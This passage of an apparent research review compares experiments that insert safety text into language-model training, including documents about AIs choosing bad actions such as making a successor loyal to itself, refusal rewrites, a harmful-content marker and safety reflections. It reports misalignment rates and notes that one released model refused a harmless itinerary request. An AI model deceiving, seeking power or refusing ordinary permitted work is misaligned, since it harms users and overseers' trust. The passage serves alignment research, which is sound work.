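
The documents gave real protection here but hardly any in the dispatch task, probably because the other 98 per cent of the conversations supported the spec, whereas the other 98 per cent of the dispatch examples were neutral. Even so, the 2 per cent of conversations that opposed the spec multiplied the misalignment rate by five. When a fifth of the conversations opposed it, the rate reached 67 per cent, as high as it would have been without any of this training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and reached that point only when 80 per cent of the conversations opposed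 the spec.

How much this matters for real models depends on how often their post-training data contradicts the developer's stated values. Some contradiction is hard to avoid in millions of conversations and tasks from many sources, particularly when the tasks reward results regardless of how the model achieved them. But 164 clear examples that contradict those values, with none that support them, are unusually one-sided.

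The dispatch task is artificial in other ways too. The charter is mostly a list of tie-breaks, and a model that understood its egalitarian purpose still couldn't work out that deferrals come before registry rank. A value such as honesty gives more guidance about new cases, so the results for the undemonstrated clauses may underestimate what reading about values can do. After the documents, Baines and colleagues used only a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's full post-training and, in the main experiments, no reasoning training or reinforcement learning. Longer training could strengthen or weaken the effects of the reading, and they acknowledge that the leading developers probably have better methods than the published ones they copied. Anthropic's experiments are closer to a real training programme, but outsiders can't repeat them because they depend on Anthropic's own models and data.

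## Safety and AI-related text inserted at different points of pretraining

The documents about values in the last section came in a separate stage after pretraining. Developers can also mix safety-related text into pretraining, and two experiments from January 2026 tested when to do so. Their results seem to conflict. In one, adding the text at the very end had the largest immediate effect, while in the other, starting 20 or 60 per cent of the way through usually worked best, though sometimes it was better to start from the beginning.

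### Documents about AI

The web contains many articles and stories about AIs that deceive or harm people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining on such text makes a model choose similar actions when a prompt casts it as an AI. One reason to expect this is the "persona selection model", the idea that a model learns many characters during pretraining and that post-training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant (summarised in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026).

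Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They also wrote 2,671 dilemmas. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For each dilemma, other language models generated thousands of news articles, research papers, film summaries and similar documents in which an AI takes the good action, and thousands more in which it takes the bad one. The researchers added one kind or the other in three ways:

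- Throughout training, with about 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.
- Only in midtraining, the last 9 per cent of the run, with 500 million tokens.
- Only in an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of which were these documents. Tice and colleagues call this the final 1 per cent of training, though it is nearer 0.2 per cent.

All the models then had the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's conversations and preference pairs but without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas in which each model chose the bad action. In the first two columns, the prompt describes the model only as an AI or an AI assistant, and in the third it also describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

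| Added documents | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 6.0 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Good AIs, final billion tokens | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Bad AIs, final billion tokens | 73.5 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

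In the base models, later insertion had a larger effect in both directions, but the schedules differed in more than position. When the documents were inserted in the final billion tokens, they made up half of the text, compared with only about 1 per cent in the other two schedules. The learning rate had also just risen again, and the base model was tested immediately afterwards, before it had time to forget the documents.

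After post-training, the model with good documents throughout was about level with the one that had them only at the end. The 2-point gap between them means little with only one training run per schedule. On 1,503 further dilemmas, for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents, the gap was slightly wider, at 9.6 per cent against 13.5. This is weak evidence for starting early, because the first model had also read eleven times as many of the documents. Developers may find the end-only result more useful, since a full training run cost about $35,000 in computing, whereas anyone with a finished base model can repeat the last billion tokens cheaply.

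The comparison between the first and second schedules is more suggestive, because both included the same documents in midtraining. The 5 billion earlier tokens made the base model slightly worse but the post-trained model considerably better. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they moved music text into pretraining, but unlike Tice and colleagues, they kept the total fixed.

The model trained throughout on documents about bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with long exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, that model's rate of bad choices had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, when the share of bad documents hadn't changed, and they have no explanation for the drop.

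For the model without added documents, post-training reduced the rate of picking the bad action only from 44.7 to 41.0 per cent. The safety examples in post-training mostly covered misuse by people, such as requests for toxic content, rather than an AI's own deception or pursuit of power. They therefore did little to contradict the documents about good AIs, whereas Baines and colleagues followed the charter documents with conflicting examples. A model can also score low without such documents. Tice and colleagues ran the same test on the released 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, which had far more training and none of their documents, and it picked the bad action in 13.6 per cent of cases.

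The documents' content matters as well as their position in training. Discarding about 9 per cent of the training data to remove most text about AI lowered the base model's rate only to 30.9 per cent. Long stories with kind AI characters were also much less effective than documents about the specific dilemmas. Much of the text in those stories is plot and scenery, and the AI is rarely in a high-stakes situation.

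### Refusals and rewritten text

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, worked with harmful web text instead of text about AI. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and used up to three interventions:

- A Llama model rewrote harmful passages so that they kept useful facts but explained the danger.
- The most harmful passages became short conversations in which the assistant declines a request, gives a reason and sometimes offers a safer alternative.
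- In one set of runs, a special marker for harmful content appeared at random points within harmful documents, at about 5 per cent of token positions.

One model trained on this material from the start, another began after 20 per cent of the tokens, and a third after 60 per cent. Until then, the two later starters trained only on text that was already safe, so a later start also delayed a model's first exposure to dangerous subjects. A fourth model trained only on safe text for the whole run.

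Sam and colleagues measured how often each model produced harmful content at three stages, using two ways of generating text. The table lists the starting points that gave the safest results.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned again on school mathematics | about 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, so leaving out harmful subjects altogether was worse than including them with explanations. The differences between schedules were clearest after the mathematics training, which was unrelated to safety. The exact best schedule at that stage is uncertain, because Sam and colleagues give it as 20 per cent in one place, 0 or 20 per cent in another, and 20 to 60 per cent in their abstract.

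### Why the method of generation matters

Ordinary sampling draws each token from the model's ten most probable tokens. SafeBeam instead generates ten candidate replies in parallel. As it generates them, it checks the probability that the model assigns to the harmful-content marker as the next token, and discards the half of the candidates for which that probability is highest.

SafeBeam therefore works only as well as the model has learned to associate the marker with harmful text, and a model that has seen the marker since its first training step has had the longest to learn this. In support of this, Sam and colleagues found that a simple probe on the last layer's activations separated safe from harmful passages most accurately when the marker had been present from the start. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the marker, so its safety depends entirely on what the model tends to write.

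The reason a delay should help with ordinary sampling is less clear. Sam and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that early interventions compete with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules, whereas later ones can build on concepts it already has. An early start generally works better with SafeBeam, but there was an exception on a test of resistance to deliberate attack. There, models whose interventions started 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining did better with SafeBeam than the one whose interventions started immediately. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference on that test.

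The amount of safety material also differed, since it was in the mixture for 600 billion tokens in one model and 240 billion in another. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, and conclude that timing itself matters. That may be so, but there could also be a best amount, beyond which more refusals and rewritten text do harm. Spreading the same amount over different parts of the run would distinguish between these explanations.

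### Whether the two experiments conflict

The two experiments hardly overlap in timing, and they measured different things. Sam's latest start left 240 billion tokens of training to go, while Tice's late insertions began after 91 per cent of the run. A model can choose the honest option in a dilemma about its successor and still give a user dangerous instructions, because a document about an AI's loyalty contains little about which requests to refuse.

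Where the two studies can be compared, they partly agree. In both, tests run straight after pretraining were a poor guide to which schedule would be safest later. Tice's model that saw the documents only in midtraining did better at first than the one that saw them throughout, but did worse after post-training. Among Sam's models, starting the safety text at 60 per cent looked good at first, but an earlier start was better after the extra mathematics training. These results fit the idea that early text has less influence on immediate behaviour but a longer-lasting effect. However, an earlier start always meant more safety text in total, and neither group tried inserting the text early and then stopping.

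The effects of late insertion can also last. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of bad choices stayed roughly the same as after post-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that models with safety data in midtraining remained stable when later fine-tuning contained less safety data, while ordinary base models became less safe. However, when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on examples of bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including the one trained throughout on text about good AIs.

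### Safety reflections

Sam's marker could appear before the harmful sentence that justified it, which limited its use as a judgement on what the model had just written. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) put a short verdict, called a safety reflection, after every passage of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labelled each passage as safe or unsafe and named the type of harm. The text ended after an unsafe verdict, so the model learned to stop there. The model generates these verdicts as part of its text, so they work with ordinary sampling.

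Li and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned them on conversations. One model had reflections only in the conversations and another had them in both stages. They then tested how well each model recognised unsafe responses.

| Reflections | Unsafe responses detected | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 80.4% | 97.8% |
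| Pretraining and post-training | 91.2% | 94.9% |

Practice during pretraining let the model catch about 11 more of every 100 unsafe responses, but it also raised somewhat more false alarms. The model's detection rate was almost as high as the 91.3 per cent achieved on the same tests by the classifier that had labelled its training text, so better labels might raise it further. The model with reflections only in post-training improved quickly with size, and Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may need reflections only in a later part of pretraining, though they didn't test this.

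Pretraining with reflections did not by itself make models safer after post-training. On average across three tests of resistance to attack, models gave unsafe replies in 40 per cent of cases with no reflections, 49 per cent with reflections only in pretraining, 10 per cent with reflections only in post-training, and 4 per cent with both. Before post-training, reflections had cut the base model's harmful completions on another test from 9.9 to 2.9 per cent. Post-training on ordinary conversations, which contain no reflections, apparently taught the model to stop making them.

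Further training on school mathematics did little harm to either model whose training conversations included reflections. During fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model that had learned reflections only in post-training soon stopped making them, while the one that had learned them in both pretraining and post-training continued for longer. To get these results, Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original conversations into the new training data and changed the chat template so that each reply opened with a reflection. Without these measures, unsafe replies from the model trained on reflections in both stages rose from 0 to 20.8 per cent after the mathematics training, and from 7 to 79.5 per cent after the harmful examples. A company can enforce both measures only if it keeps the model's weights private.

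Li and colleagues also argue that cleaning the training data can't make a model safe, because the model can infer harmful answers from harmless text. They built an artificial world of invented compounds and effects, in which asking what a compound does is acceptable but asking how to cause a harmful effect is not. They removed every passage that answered the second kind of question and trained a small model on the rest. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still gave the correct harmful answer in 43.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 62.0 per cent when they rewrote those passages as warnings instead, and 2.2 per cent when they used reflections.

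In the artificial world, rewriting did worse than removal, whereas in Sam's experiment the model trained only on safe text did worst. A difference in scoring may explain this. In the artificial world, only a correct answer counted as harmful, so a model could score well by not knowing the fact. Sam's tests counted willingness to help as harmful, whether or not the help was accurate.

### The cost to general ability

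The three groups used different tests, so only the differences within each row are meaningful.

| Study | Comparison model | Models with safety text |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, seven tests | 49 | 45 (throughout), 47 (midtraining), 47 (final billion) |
| Sam and colleagues, seven tests | 36.1 (safe text only) | 37.2 (from 0%), 36.7 (from 20%), 35.6 (from 60%) |
| Li and colleagues, six tests | 47.6 | 46.8 |

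MMLU fell from 53 to 47 in both models that saw documents about good AIs late in training, though Tice and colleagues describe the drops in test scores as minor and say that MMLU stayed largely the same. When the documents appeared throughout training, MMLU fell only to 51, but scores dropped from 85 to 74 on an easy science test and from 66 to 55 on a test of physical common sense. When they added the same documents to data without other text about AI, those two scores barely changed, but mathematics fell by 11 points. Because the drops occurred on different tests, they seem partly due to chance variation between runs. Scores on PopQA, the most direct test of stored facts in the set, barely changed.

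In Sam's experiment, starting the interventions earliest gave the highest average score. The largest difference was on TriviaQA, where the model scored 12.7 per cent with interventions from the start and 6.0 per cent with safe text only. The rewritten passages may have taught the model more facts, or the refusal conversations may have made it more used to answering questions. Sam and colleagues didn't include a model trained on ordinary web text, so their figures don't show whether the interventions lowered scores compared with normal pretraining.

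With reflections, scores on general tests fell by less than a point. Instruction-following improved slightly, from 27.4 to 28.1 per cent, and the share of harmless requests that received a helpful reply rose from 93.7 to 96.0 per cent.

Averages like these can hide refusals of harmless requests. Sam and colleagues found little sign of this problem with ordinary sampling. But Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM, a released model of the same size whose pretraining included similar rewriting and refusals from the start. It was trained on six times as much text and had the best general score of the models they compared, 51.7, but it scored only 13.1 per cent on instruction-following. It also refused to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan because the style was supposedly culturally inappropriate. SafeLM also had different post-training, so its caution may not come from pretraining.
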